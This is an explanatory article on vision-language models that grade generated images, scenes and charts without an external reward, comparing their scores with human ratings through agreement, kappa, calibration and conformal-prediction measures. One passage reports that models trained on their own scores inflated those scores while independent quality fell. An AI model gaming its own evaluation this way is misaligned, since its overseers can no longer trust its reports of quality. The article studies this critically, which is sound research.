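# Self-Assessment by Vision-Language Models Without an External Reward: How Well Their Scores Track Task Quality

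## What does it mean for a model to grade visual work without a reward?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Researchers and developers now often use VLMs as judges, which means showing the model a generated image, a rendered 3D scene, an animation or a video of a robot at work and asking it for a score. A VLM judge costs far less than a panel of human raters, and it can grade work that has no answer key.

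Some judges only score finished work, for instance when researchers rank image generators, and an inflated score then misleads readers of the ranking. Other judges are part of the system that makes the work. Their scores determine whether a draft is revised, which draft the user gets, and sometimes what the system learns, so an inflated score makes the system stop revising too early or save a bad example as a good one.

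### No external reward

In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, a reward is a number that measures how well an attempt went. An external reward is a quality signal from outside the model, such as an answer key, a program check or a human rating. A chess program has one because the rules determine who won, but an instruction such as "build a sandstone palace" doesn't provide one. In *Creative Agents* (2023), Zhang, Cai and colleagues had AI agents follow instructions of this kind to construct buildings in the video game Minecraft. They formally described the task as a Markov decision process without reward. The description lists the states of the game, the possible actions, the rules that lead from one state to the next, and the starting states. It has no reward function because the task has no fixed target or best solution.

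"Reward-free" here means that there is no external reward and the model's own score is used instead. A system can still optimize for that score. Other papers use the term differently. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent first explores with no reward at all and receives a reward function afterwards. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) apply the term to coding agents that rewrite their own software without seeing any results from the tasks they will later face, and without scoring themselves instead. The closest use to the one here is in *Agent0-VL* (2025), where a model acts as its own critic under "zero external reward supervision".

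Many working systems are only partly reward-free. *Video-Coder* (2026) describes a model that writes programs for the 3D software Blender, runs them, and revises them. The surrounding software reports syntax errors, crashes, empty frames, videos in which nothing moves, and objects that drift out of view. These program checks do not depend on anyone's opinion, but a video can pass all of them and still show an ugly scene or the wrong one, so a judge has to check for those problems.

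### What the judge receives and returns

The model is usually given the task, the work in a form it can see, and a rubric, or written list of criteria. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, a screenshot and a text prompt. In the prompt, they described the model as "a critic with high aesthetic abilities", repeated the building instruction, and listed four aspects: correctness (whether the building matched the instruction), complexity (whether it was large and intricate), quality (whether it looked good), and functionality (whether it had rooms and entrances). GPT-4V had to score each aspect out of ten and then give a total. In a second prompt, they showed it two buildings side by side and asked only which was better, left or right.

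To check these verdicts, Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to 49 people. The team compared the agents in pairs and counted how often GPT-4V and the people ranked the same agent higher. They agreed on 67% of comparisons for the total score and 62.5% for the left-or-right choice, with agreement on single aspects ranging from 52% to 71%. The team concluded that a VLM can be a good evaluator for creative tasks, which seems generous because random guessing would agree with people about half the time. The result is also three years old, and current models are much stronger.

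One difficulty in the set-up remains with newer models. A judge sees pictures of the work, and a screenshot of a house from outside gives little evidence about its rooms. Some of the houses were in fact solid blocks. More recent set-ups supply more views. In *optimize_anything* (2026), a method for improving code and other text, the judge of a 3D object gets three screenshots taken from evenly spaced positions. For flat drawings, the judge rates one aspect per call from 0 to 100, with twelve aspects for a pelican riding a bicycle. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 223 Blender tasks, combines renders from several viewpoints with an inspection of the scene and 2,651 yes-or-no criteria, about twelve per task. The strongest agent, GPT-6-Astra, scored 79.9 overall but met every criterion on only 42.2% of tasks, so a high average can hide many flawed pieces.

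The grading model returns a score, usually with some reasons and sometimes with a verdict such as accept or reject. The rubric may define what each number means. In *Vision2Code* (2026), where models write code to recreate a picture, the judge compares the original with the recreation on a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 means a near-exact result, a 3 means a good one with noticeable problems, and a 0 means a blank or broken one. The judge returns scores by category with short reasons, and ordinary software calculates the final score.

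### One turn of the loop

Zhang and colleagues used the score only at the end. If the agent's building code crashed, the agent tried again, but a low score for beauty had no effect. *COMFYCLAW* (2026), by Li, Liu and colleagues, uses the score during the process. Their system controls ComfyUI, a program in which users assemble an image-generation pipeline from connected blocks. A user might ask, for example, for a clock to the left of three glass pigs.

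The agent, a language model that can also see, first makes a pipeline. ComfyUI runs it and renders an image. The agent then turns judge and splits the request into requirements that an image either meets or fails: there is a clock, there are three pigs, the pigs are glass, the clock is on the left. It marks each one pass or fail with a short justification, and adds a detail score out of ten for the image as a whole. The system combines these into one number:

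$$r = 0.6 \cdot \frac{\text{requirements passed}}{\text{all requirements}} + 0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{detail score}}{10}$$

With three of the four requirements met and a detail score of 7, *r* is 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73. The system then sends the agent the failed requirements, a description of what went wrong and where, and suggested edits. The agent revises the pipeline and renders again. The loop stops when *r* passes a set threshold or the rounds run out. The system delivers the image with the highest *r* from any round, because revision does not always help. In Li and colleagues' run of this request, one middle draft lost the clock or the pigs.

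The score for that request rose from 0.31 to 0.96, but it came from the same judge whose feedback guided the revision. Human ratings are better evidence. With Claude as the agent, two annotators gave the finished images an average of 4.49 out of 5, against 3.65 for a single pass without feedback. With a second image generator, the averages were 4.53 and 4.26. The full system also reuses skills learned on earlier requests, so these gains don't show how much the scoring contributed on its own.

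*ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by holding the number of images fixed. Every method started from the same first image and could make one more if the judge rejected it. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether the delivered image met every item on a checklist, and its findings were not used to revise the images. First images alone passed 53.4% of the time. Making a second image from the same prompt and letting the judge pick the better one added 1.6 percentage points. Rewriting the prompt knowing only that the image had failed added 3.2 points. Rewriting it to address the specific defects the judge found, while keeping the original requirements fixed, added 12.3 points. In this test, the judge's written reasons improved the pass rate far more than its choice between two images, although a model rather than people did the final check.

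### Who judges, and what the score decides

Han and colleagues keep their image generator fixed and use a separate VLM to score each image on five dimensions. The system accepts an image if its weighted score is at least 4.5 out of 5 and no serious fault triggers a veto. Otherwise it allows up to two rounds of repair and then falls back on the highest-scoring image. The generator therefore does not grade its own images, but there is still no external reward because the scores come from another model's judgment.

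In self-assessment, the model that made the work, or a copy of it, also scores it. Li and colleagues' agent does this, though a separate generator draws the pixels, so the agent grades a picture it specified but did not draw. In the best-rated Minecraft builder, GPT-4V similarly wrote the building code and scored the building. Some newer models both draw and interpret images, so they can grade pictures they drew themselves. *SRUM* (2025) uses the image-understanding part of such a model to score the images that model has drawn.

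The third arrangement concerns what the system does with the score afterwards, and it can be used with either kind of judge. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Vision in the Era of Agents*, separate feedback that changes only the current task from feedback whose results the system keeps for later ones. Li and colleagues' system does both. It files a run as a success if *r* is at least 0.9 and as a failure otherwise, and the agent writes new skills from each group. The system adopts a skill if the average *r* does not fall on three test prompts, which the agent also writes. It uses no outside signal of quality at any point. ManimAgent, which makes animations, likewise uses a fixed VLM's scores to choose which records of past work to reuse.

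The score can also train the model directly. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google's Gemini model sets tasks for an agent in virtual worlds and scores its attempts from the screen, without access to the game's internal state. The agent then trains on the scored attempts. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes how robot reward models work on the same principle. The training reward comes from a separate VLM in *Stable-Layers* (2026) and from the model itself in *SRUM*.

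A wrong score in a single loop affects only one image, but a wrong score in a skill library or a training run affects everything the system makes afterwards. Training can also damage the judge. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained models on their own scores and saw those scores rise while independent measures of quality fell. The damage was worse when the maker and judge shared trainable weights, because each update to one also changed the other.

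### Scores, pairs and rankings

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of VLM judges, sets out three formats for a judge's opinion. A pointwise score is a number for one item on its own, such as 4 out of 5. A pairwise comparison picks the better of two items and may allow a tie. A ranking orders a whole batch from best to worst.

The choice of scoring format has large effects. *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a study of language-model judges, found that the format explained 97–99% of the variation in the structure of the scores, while the choice of judge explained under 0.5%. The judge mattered more for agreement with a reference, mainly because one of the three judges was weak. For images and video, *GenArena* (2026) reports that the same model agrees with people more often when it compares pairs than when it scores items separately.

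Pairwise comparison may not suit every system. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since five images already make ten pairs. More seriously, a pairwise verdict does not show whether either image is good. A loop that has to decide when to stop needs something like an absolute score, or a fixed reference image of known quality to compare against.

### Measuring a judge on five images

Suppose people rate five images 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores the same images on the same scale. The pass mark is 3.

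| Image | People | Judge | Judge minus people | People's verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | +2 | fail | pass |
| B | 2 | 3.5 | +1.5 | fail | pass |
| C | 3 | 4 | +1 | pass | pass |
| D | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | pass | pass |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | pass | pass |

Rank correlation measures whether two raters put items in the same order. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and for this judge it is 1. Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, is also at its maximum of 1, because the judge's score is always 2.5 plus half the people's score.

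Exact agreement is the share of items on which judge and people give the same answer. For the scores it is one in five, since only image E matches. For the pass-or-fail verdicts it is three in five, which sounds respectable until one notices that the judge passes everything. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$, subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each verdict, and rescales the result:

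$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A judge that always outputs "pass" will agree with people 60% of the time, because that is how often people choose "pass". So $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.6 and kappa is 0, the value for pure chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, which people seldom reach with one another. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of text judges, the average kappa between human raters was 0.801. The level of agreement between people, called the human ceiling, is the sensible benchmark for a judge.

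Mean signed error is the average of the judge's score minus the people's score. Here it is +1, so the judge is lenient by one point on average. The sign shows the direction of the error, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so a judge can be far off on individual answers and still have a mean near zero. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that Grok 4.3, used as a text judge, scored some answers well above the human experts and others well below, but its average was close to theirs. Mean absolute error ignores the signs, so such errors don't cancel. In the five-image case, both measures come to 1.

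Calibration is how closely a judge's stated scores or confidence match the measured quality or success rate. The judge in the table is poorly calibrated because it gives a 3 where people give a 1. If a judge's stated confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the items it passes with 80% confidence should deserve to pass.

The table does not show repeatability, which is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it scores the same input again. Measuring it takes repeated runs, and Chen and colleagues used six in the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* tests. High repeatability does not prove that a judge is accurate. As *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out, a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would repeat itself perfectly. Averaging many runs does not remove a consistent bias either. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, repetition gave a more precise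 estimate of a score that was still wrong.

The judge in the table is useful for some tasks but not others. A system that makes all five images and keeps the highest-scoring one will deliver image E, the right choice. A system that makes them one at a time and stops at the first one that passes will deliver image A, which people rate 1. Li and colleagues' loop uses both rules, so a judge like this would work for only part of it. In training, the judge's usefulness also depends on the method. Chen and Pan's method subtracts the average score of a group of images and divides by the spread, which makes the judge's five scores identical to people's. A training run that kept every image above the pass mark would also learn from A and B.

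Real judges show the same split. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports VLM judges that order responses correctly but give them unreliable absolute scores. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, measures agreement at the pass mark separately because a high correlation does not guarantee it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found that, at the same pass mark, more answers passed on the judges' scores than on the reference labels.

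For the five images, raising the pass mark from 3 to 4 makes the judge pass exactly the images that people pass. But choosing the right pass mark requires the human ratings, which a system with no external reward does not have.

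## How closely do the scores match human judgement?

When a system has no human ratings, researchers can check its judge on similar work. They collect human ratings for a sample of that work, have the judge score the same sample, and compare the scores with the ratings.

Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, was an early large test of this kind. It used 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including photographs, charts, maths problems and web pages. Six models wrote about 17,000 responses. Six of the paper's authors then judged responses by hand, and eleven VLMs judged them too, using pointwise scores, pairwise comparisons and rankings.

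GPT-4V came closest to the human raters in all three formats. Its scores from 1 to 5 had an average correlation of 0.49 with theirs, compared with 0.17 to 0.30 for the other judges in the main comparison. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with the human raters 77% of the time with ties excluded and 64% with ties included. For rankings, the team counted the edits needed to turn one order into the other and divided by the length. GPT-4V averaged 0.36 on this measure, where 0 means identical orders. The team concluded that VLMs were good at picking the better of two responses but diverged from people when scoring and ranking.

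These figures are in different units, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. If two sets of scores follow a bell curve and have correlation *r*, the chance that they put two random items in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For *r* = 0.49, this comes to about 66%, compared with 77% for direct comparison. The conversion is rough because scores from 1 to 5 don't follow a smooth bell curve and the pairwise test used different responses. Still, direct comparison seems only moderately better, by roughly ten percentage points.

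Part of the scoring problem was that some judges used little of the scale. Gemini gave most responses about a 4 and seldom gave a 1 or a 2, which left little variation to compare with human scores. Agreement also varied by subject, and GPT-4V's correlation with human scores was 0.65 on charts and 0.19 on web pages.

Chen and colleagues also showed people the models' finished judgements and asked whether they agreed. People agreed with 70% of GPT-4V's scores and 79% of its comparisons. This is a lenient test, because a person may accept a 4 when they would have given a 3 themselves. The main results also lack a measure of how well people agree with each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from the model judges. The models were mostly grading text about images, which is a different task from grading an image or scene that a model has generated.

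### Ordering 3D scenes

Some results from 2026 are much better. In *Code4Scene*, Ye, Mantri and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that build scenes in Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. In one task, the agent has to build a whole scene from a written description and a catalog of objects. A VLM judges the scene as a whole from overview images, which makes up 60% of the score. Another 20% comes from individual requirements in the description, most of which the VLM checks in close-up views. The last 20% comes from the engine, which measures whether objects float or intersect. The team compared human judgements with this combined score, so the VLM's verdicts alone might match them more or less closely.

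The human judgements came from seven students, who ranked scenes by seven agents for each of 16 prompts. They saw three anonymous scenes at a time and ranked them without ties. For each prompt, seven trios covered all 21 pairs of agents exactly once, and three students ranked each trio, which gave 336 rankings and 1,008 pairwise preferences in total. The team combined these into a consensus order with a Plackett-Luce model, which assigns each scene a strength. A scene's chance of coming first in a group is its share of the group's total strength.

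For the final check, Ye and colleagues used four of the prompts, with 84 pairs of scenes. The score agreed with the consensus on 73 of the 84 pairs (86.9%). It agreed with 79.4% of the individual preferences, and the students agreed with each other 81.0% of the time.

It would be a mistake to set 86.9% beside 81.0% and conclude that the score beats people. A consensus averages out individual slips, so it is easier to match than one person is. Suppose each student picks the scene that most people would prefer with probability *p*, and that the students' slips are independent. Two students then agree with probability

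$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and agreement of 81.0% implies that *p* is about 0.89. By the same reasoning, a score that matches individuals 79.4% of the time picks the generally preferred scene about 87% of the time, very close to the 86.9% observed. On these four prompts, the score did slightly worse than a typical student would.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights of 20, 60 and 20 after exploring the human data for all 16 prompts, so the four holdout prompts could have influenced the score. They call the result internal validation and say that it does not establish above-human performance.

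They also fitted new weights to the other twelve prompts alone. Agreement with individual preferences rose from 76.7% to 80.8% on those twelve, but on the four holdout prompts it was 76.2%, lower than the 79.4% for the original weights. The new weights had overfitted to quirks of the twelve prompts, and the original ones may have benefited from quirks of all sixteen. The original score also did better on the holdout prompts than it did overall. Across all sixteen prompts, it matched about 77.4% of individual preferences, while the students matched each other on 80.8%. This gap of more than three points is about twice the gap on the holdout prompts.

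The comparison has two other limits. The students saw four overview pictures of each scene, while the score also drew on close-ups and engine measurements. The team has not checked its score for scene editing against human judgments.

### Marking charts against a rubric

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report higher agreement with human judgement on a more structured task. Their benchmark, *DV-World*, tests AI agents on making charts and dashboards in spreadsheets, adapting old charts to new data, and sorting out vague requests. A VLM scores the result against a rubric in which each item has a maximum score.

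To check the marking, people and five VLMs applied the rubrics to the same 210 tasks, with more than 3,000 items in total. The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Agreement was 0.903 between people and 0.821 between people and the best judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash. For the other four judges, agreement with people ranged from 0.778 to 0.815. When the team ranked whole agents by their total marks, four of the five judges produced the same order as people.

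Gemini-2.5-Flash is a small model, but it did slightly better than the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and the newer Gemini-3-Flash. This is probably because experts make most of the difficult judgements when they write the rubric, before any model sees the chart. Meng and colleagues report that experts spent about six hours on each rubric for three of the task groups and revised it until they agreed. They also looked at outputs from five models so that the rubric would not penalize valid but unexpected solutions. If each of the 130 tasks in those groups has its own rubric, the rubrics took about 780 hours of expert time.

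This limits how far the result applies to a system that works without an external reward, because no expert has spent six hours deciding what a good answer to a user's new request looks like. The judge has to write its own criteria or work from general ones, and a kappa of 0.82 is little evidence of how well it would do either.

### Judging values in pictures

The clearest case of weak agreement comes from *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which studied the cultural values that image generators put into neutral scenes. For example, when asked for a teacher and students communicating in a classroom, one generator might draw a teacher lecturing to rows of raised hands, which suggests acceptance of authority. Another might draw a teacher leaning in to listen to a student, which suggests equality.

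In one test, three people and three VLM judges (Gemini, Muse and Luna) compared 60 pairs of images. The images in each pair came from the same prompt but different generators. The people and VLMs said which image expressed a given value more strongly, or that the two were about the same. Each VLM judge saw every pair in both left-right orders, and its answer counted only if it was the same both times.

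The judges agreed with one another on 74% of pairs (kappa 0.55), while the three people agreed on only 54% (kappa 0.30). Gemini agreed with the majority of the people at a kappa of 0.30, Muse at 0.14 and Luna at 0.12.

Most of the disagreement was over ties. By majority vote, people rated the two images about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, while the judges did so in only 5. In the 30 pairs where people preferred one image, the judges chose the same one 22 times. The judges matched people on 23 of all 60 pairs (38%), so they agreed on only one of the 30 pairs that people called equal. In a revision loop, a judge like this would keep rating one draft above another when people see no difference.

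Lyu and colleagues also found good agreement in the same study's main evaluation, in which models judged whether an image contained any evidence of a value. Three models proposed visible evidence, such as the teacher's posture. Three models then checked whether each item was in the picture and whether it supported the value, and the majority decided. Across 720 decisions on 60 images, these verdicts had a kappa of 0.65 with the majority of three human reviewers. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters.

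The kappa of 0.65 somewhat overstates the agreement, because the people and the models were reviewing the same list of proposed evidence. When the human reviewers instead worked from evidence that models had predicted from the scenario alone, the kappa fell to 0.45. The automatic check also detected only 187 of the 286 values that people identified, though just 15 of its 202 positive verdicts were for values that people had not identified.

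A cheaper version of the check did much worse on one value, the need for certainty. Its decisions matched people's 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20 because nearly all the matches were on images where neither detected this value. The check detected it in 2 of the 16 cases where people saw it.

The table compares the main results of these studies. For the 3D scenes, the kappas are calculated from the agreement percentages, assuming that chance agreement on a two-way choice is 50%.

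| Study | Decision | Judge | Sample | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Points for each rubric item | Gemini-2.5-Flash, best of five | 210 tasks, over 3,000 items | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Ye and colleagues | Which of two scenes is better | VLM verdicts plus engine checks | 84 pairs from 4 prompts | 0.59 (individuals) | 0.62 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Is there evidence of a value? | Majority of three models | 60 images, 720 decisions | 0.65 (majority) | 0.62 (alpha) |
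| Lyu and colleagues | Which image shows it more strongly? | Gemini, best of three | 60 pairs | 0.30 (majority) | 0.30 |

Gemini is probably below the level of a typical annotator, although its 0.30 in the last row appears to reach the human ceiling. That figure measures agreement with the majority of three people, which is easier to match than a single person's judgement. Sixty pairs are also too few to measure any of these judges' agreement precisely.

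### Why agreement among judges proves little

Agreement among several models does not show that their scores match human judgement, though developers without human ratings often rely on it. On the 60 image pairs, three model judges agreed with one another far more than the people did, but they were mostly wrong about ties in the same way.

A small model makes the reason plain. Suppose the score from judge *i* is

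$$J_i = Q + B + E_i$$

where *Q* is quality as people see it, *B* is an error that all the judges share, and *E* is an error peculiar to one judge. Let the three parts be independent, with variances of 1, 2 and 1. Any two judges then have a correlation of 0.75 with each other, because they have both *Q* and *B* in common. Each judge's correlation with quality is only 0.5.

Adding judges does not help much. Averaging three judges' scores raises the correlation with quality from 0.50 to 0.55, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to 0.58. Averaging cancels out the errors specific to each judge but not the errors they share. VLMs can easily share errors because their training data overlaps and their training methods are similar.

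Lyu and colleagues found that the majority vote of their three judges had a kappa of 0.15 with the people's majority, half of what Gemini achieved alone. Agreement above chance among judges shows that they are responding to something in the images, but only a comparison with people or another outside standard can show whether it is the right thing.

### Sketches and planted faults

In *SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026), models drew on top of an image to explain an answer, for instance by tracing the path of a falling ball. Gemini-3-Flash rated the drawings from 1 to 5 for plausibility and clarity, and people also rated drawings.

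| System that made the drawings | Judge's mean | People's mean | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SketchVLM with Gemini-3-Pro | 3.70 | 4.14 | −0.44 |
| SketchVLM with GPT-5 | 2.26 | 3.70 | −1.44 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.60 | 3.08 | −0.48 |
| ViLaSR | 1.81 | 1.74 | +0.07 |
| ThinkMorph | 1.63 | 1.24 | +0.39 |

The judge and the people ranked the same system first but swapped second and third place. Their mean scores have a correlation of 0.85, but the judge scored the GPT-5 drawings almost a point and a half lower than people did, on a scale with four points between top and bottom. A pass mark applied to the judge's scores could therefore easily have rejected a system that people liked.

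These are also averages over many drawings, but a loop that must accept or reject a single draft is affected by the judge's error on that draft.

In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of human disagreement by deliberately adding faults to answers. They study AI assistance for blind and low-vision people, in which a model watches a video and answers a question about it. The team defined 12 kinds of fault and had Claude-Sonnet-4.6 insert them into correct answers, for example by leaving out an obstacle or saying that an unsafe path is safe. Seven judges then had up to two guesses to name the kind of fault.

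The best judge, GPT-5.4, was right 52.6% of the time. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 reached 45.9%, although it had planted the faults in the answers, and the best open-source model reached 24.6%. Two random guesses out of 12 would be right about 17% of the time. When an answer contained two faults, GPT-5.4 found at least one in 78.9% of cases and both in 20.6%.

Errors in the answer key explain little of this. Two members of the team checked 200 of the altered answers and found the intended fault in 94.8% of them and an unintended one in 6.8%, with a kappa of 0.85 between the two checkers. But the task is harder than scoring, because a judge may notice that an answer is bad and still put the fault in the wrong category. When Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 a correct answer and a faulty one side by side, it chose the correct one in both orders 65.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from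 guessing.

Identifying faults correctly is especially important for revision. In the image-repair test by Han and colleagues, most of the improvement came from telling the system which defects the judge had found. A judge that can rank two drafts but misidentifies what is wrong with the weaker one will misdirect the next revision.

### What separates strong agreement from weak

Four factors could each explain at least some of these results: the rubric, the choice between comparing and rating, how visible the criteria are, and how much people agree with each other. The studies tested some of these explanations, but the others remain guesses.

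The obvious difference between the charts and the value comparisons is that the charts were marked with a detailed rubric, but no study here isolates the rubric's effect. Meng and colleagues did not have the same judges mark the same charts without the expert rubrics, so the benefit attributed to the rubrics above is an inference. It is plausible because people agreed unusually well when they used the same rubrics. However, even with a rubric for plausibility and clarity, the judge in Collins and colleagues misjudged one system badly.

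There is better evidence that judges agree with people more when they compare items than when they rate them. Chen and colleagues tested both formats with the same judges, and *GenArena* later found the same advantage for images and video. But the 2026 results show that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for high agreement, since the highest agreement in the table came from awarding points one item at a time and the lowest came from comparing pairs. The difficult pairs were difficult because judges could declare a tie. The students who ranked 3D scenes had to pick a winner every time, so that study could not have shown whether a judge sees differences where people see none.

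The evidence on visible criteria is partial. Lyu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.65 when they asked whether something was in the picture, but at most 0.30 when they asked how strongly it came across. Both tests used the same kinds of images and values, so comparing them is more informative than comparing separate studies. However, the tests also differed in format and in the evidence people saw, so visibility may not account for the whole gap.

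Zhao and colleagues varied the type of fault in the answers while keeping the judges and the type of material the same. Even the best judges did poorly when an answer left out relevant evidence or failed to ask a necessary question. In both cases the judge has to notice that something is missing, which supports the idea that visible criteria are easier to judge. But the judges also struggled with answers that contradicted themselves, even though the contradictions were visible in the text.

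The judges' results closely track agreement among people. In the table, the judge's figure is 0.82 where human agreement is 0.90, 0.59 and 0.65 where it is about 0.62, and 0.30 where it is 0.30. None of the studies deliberately varied human agreement, so this is a correlation across four rather different tests. The pattern is looser within the value study. Human agreement was 0.76 for enjoyment against restraint and 0.54 for individualism, close to the automatic check's 0.72 and 0.52, but for achievement against care it was only 0.57, while the check reached 0.72.

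Part of the explanation must be that ambiguous work is hard for everyone to judge. If people can't agree on which of two pictures is more individualistic, there may be no stable answer for a judge to find. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the results for Muse and Luna, which did far worse than Gemini on the same 60 pairs.

The spread of quality in the sample probably affects agreement too, although none of the studies tested this. The seven agents in the 3D study ranged from small open models to strong commercial ones, so many of their scenes must have been easy to tell apart. A system revising its own work compares successive drafts by one model, which are likely to be much closer in quality. More of its comparisons would then resemble the 30 pairs that people called about the same, and published figures would overstate how often its judge agrees with people.

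## Can the number be read as an absolute score?

Stopping a loop at 4 out of 5 means assuming that a draft with that score is as good as the ones people rate 4. The judge in the five-image table ranked the images perfectly, but its scores did not match people's ratings.

In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues measured how much a single score reveals. They turned each score into a range, such as 2.0 to 4.8, so that about 90% of the ranges would contain the score a person had given. The narrower the range, the more precisely the judge's output indicates the human score, and a range that covers most of the scale gives little information about it.

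### From a score to a range

The method is called conformal prediction. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already applied it to language models that judge text. The method requires items that people have rated, and it has four steps.

1. Read the judge's probabilities. Before a model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to every digit it could write. The method takes the logarithms of the probabilities for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Two judges may both write a 4, one with 98% of the probability on it and the other with 45%.
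2. Fit a predictor. Using some of the human-rated items, a small program learns to turn these five numbers into a predicted human score.
3. Collect the errors. On other human-rated items, the program compares its predictions with the human scores and sorts the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Output a range. For a new item, the range is the prediction plus or minus an error from near the top of that list.

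With *n* items in step 3, a prediction $\hat{y}$ for the new item, and a target of 90%, the range is

$$[\hat{y} - \hat{q},\ \hat{y} + \hat{q}]$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the error at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$ in the sorted list. With 99 items, that is the 90th smallest error. If it is 1.4 points and the prediction is 3.4, the range runs from 2.0 to 4.8.

The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new item in among the old ones would not change their joint distribution. The new item's error is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th in size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even for a bad judge, whose ranges are wide but still contain the human score 90% of the time.

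A random split of one dataset satisfies the assumption, but a revision loop probably doesn't. The agent writes each revision in response to the judge's complaints, so the revisions are not a random sample of the work that people rated. A new image generator or a new kind of request causes the same problem.

Kumar and colleagues tested eight versions of the method. They mostly used one in which a small neural network estimates the probability of each score on a fine grid, so the range can be wider for some items than for others.

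### Three judges and a constant

Kumar and colleagues used 5,717 answers to questions about images from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, each scored from 1 to 5 by one person. They used a random half for calibration and the other half for testing, and repeated this with ten different splits. The judges were LLaVA-Critic, a small open model trained to evaluate; Phi-4, an open reasoning model twice its size; and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast commercial model from 2025. None was among the strongest models when the paper appeared.

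The last row of the table shows what would happen if the judge were replaced by a program that ignores the picture and always answers 4, with a range of 2 to 5. The figures in this row come from the paper's counts of human scores.

| Judge | Same score as the person | Within one point | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Average width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 32.2% | 75.1% | 1.031 | 0.40 | 3.05 |
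| Phi-4 | 34.2% | 76.1% | 1.005 | 0.30 | 3.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 70.3% | 1.122 | 0.46 | 2.85 |
| Always 4, range 2 to 5 | 31.3% | 76.4% | 1.035 | none | 3.00 |

On the scale of 1 to 5, the judges' scores were about as close to the human scores as a constant 4. The judges' ranges contained 89% to 90% of the human scores, but a fixed range of 2 to 5 is about as wide and contains 88.8%, because people gave few answers a 1. The judges still responded to the answers, since their scores had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.46 with the human scores and a constant has none.

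Human scores on this benchmark are whole numbers, so Kumar and colleagues also rounded the ends of the ranges outward. This increased the average widths to between 3.41 and 3.70. For LLaVA-Critic, 68.8% of the rounded ranges were more than three points wide. Because their ends are whole numbers, these ranges ran from 1 to 5 and ruled out no possible score.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over all items, and coverage can be much lower for bad answers, which a revision loop most needs to score reliably. Before rounding, LLaVA-Critic's ranges contained the human score for 99.7% of the answers that people rated 3 but only 53.0% of those they rated 1.

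When the predictor received all three judges' probabilities, the average width was 3.14, worse than with Gemini alone. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), however, develops the method for several text judges.

### Ranking and scoring on different tasks

The width of the ranges varied a lot across the benchmark's 14 datasets. LLaVA-Critic's average width was 2.08 points on AesBench, which covers image aesthetics, and 3.50 on InfographicsVQA, which consists of questions about infographics. The paper also gives widths as percentages, but it divides by 4 in some places and by 5 in others, so points are safer to compare. The three judges largely agreed on which datasets were hard. LLaVA-Critic's widths had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Phi-4's and 0.82 with Gemini's.

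Kumar and colleagues noticed that some of the widest ranges came with some of the highest correlations. They call this ranking-scoring decoupling and measure it with a Ranking-Scoring Gap:

$$\text{gap} = |\rho| - \left(1 - \frac{w}{4}\right)$$

$\rho$ is the judge's correlation with the human scores, and *w* is the average width of the ranges. The term in brackets is the share of the scale that the ranges rule out. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the judge ranks better than it scores. The gap is 0.507 − 0.23 = 0.277 for ChartQA, a dataset of questions about charts, and 0.402 − 0.48 = −0.078 for AesBench.

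| Dataset | Subject | Correlation | Width | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench | aesthetics of images | 0.402 | 2.08 | −0.078 |
| WIT | general knowledge with images | 0.164 | 2.38 | −0.241 |
| ChartQA | charts | 0.507 | 3.08 | 0.277 |
| MathVista | visual mathematics | 0.376 | 3.37 | 0.219 |
| DiffusionDB | AI-generated images | 0.089 | 3.41 | −0.059 |
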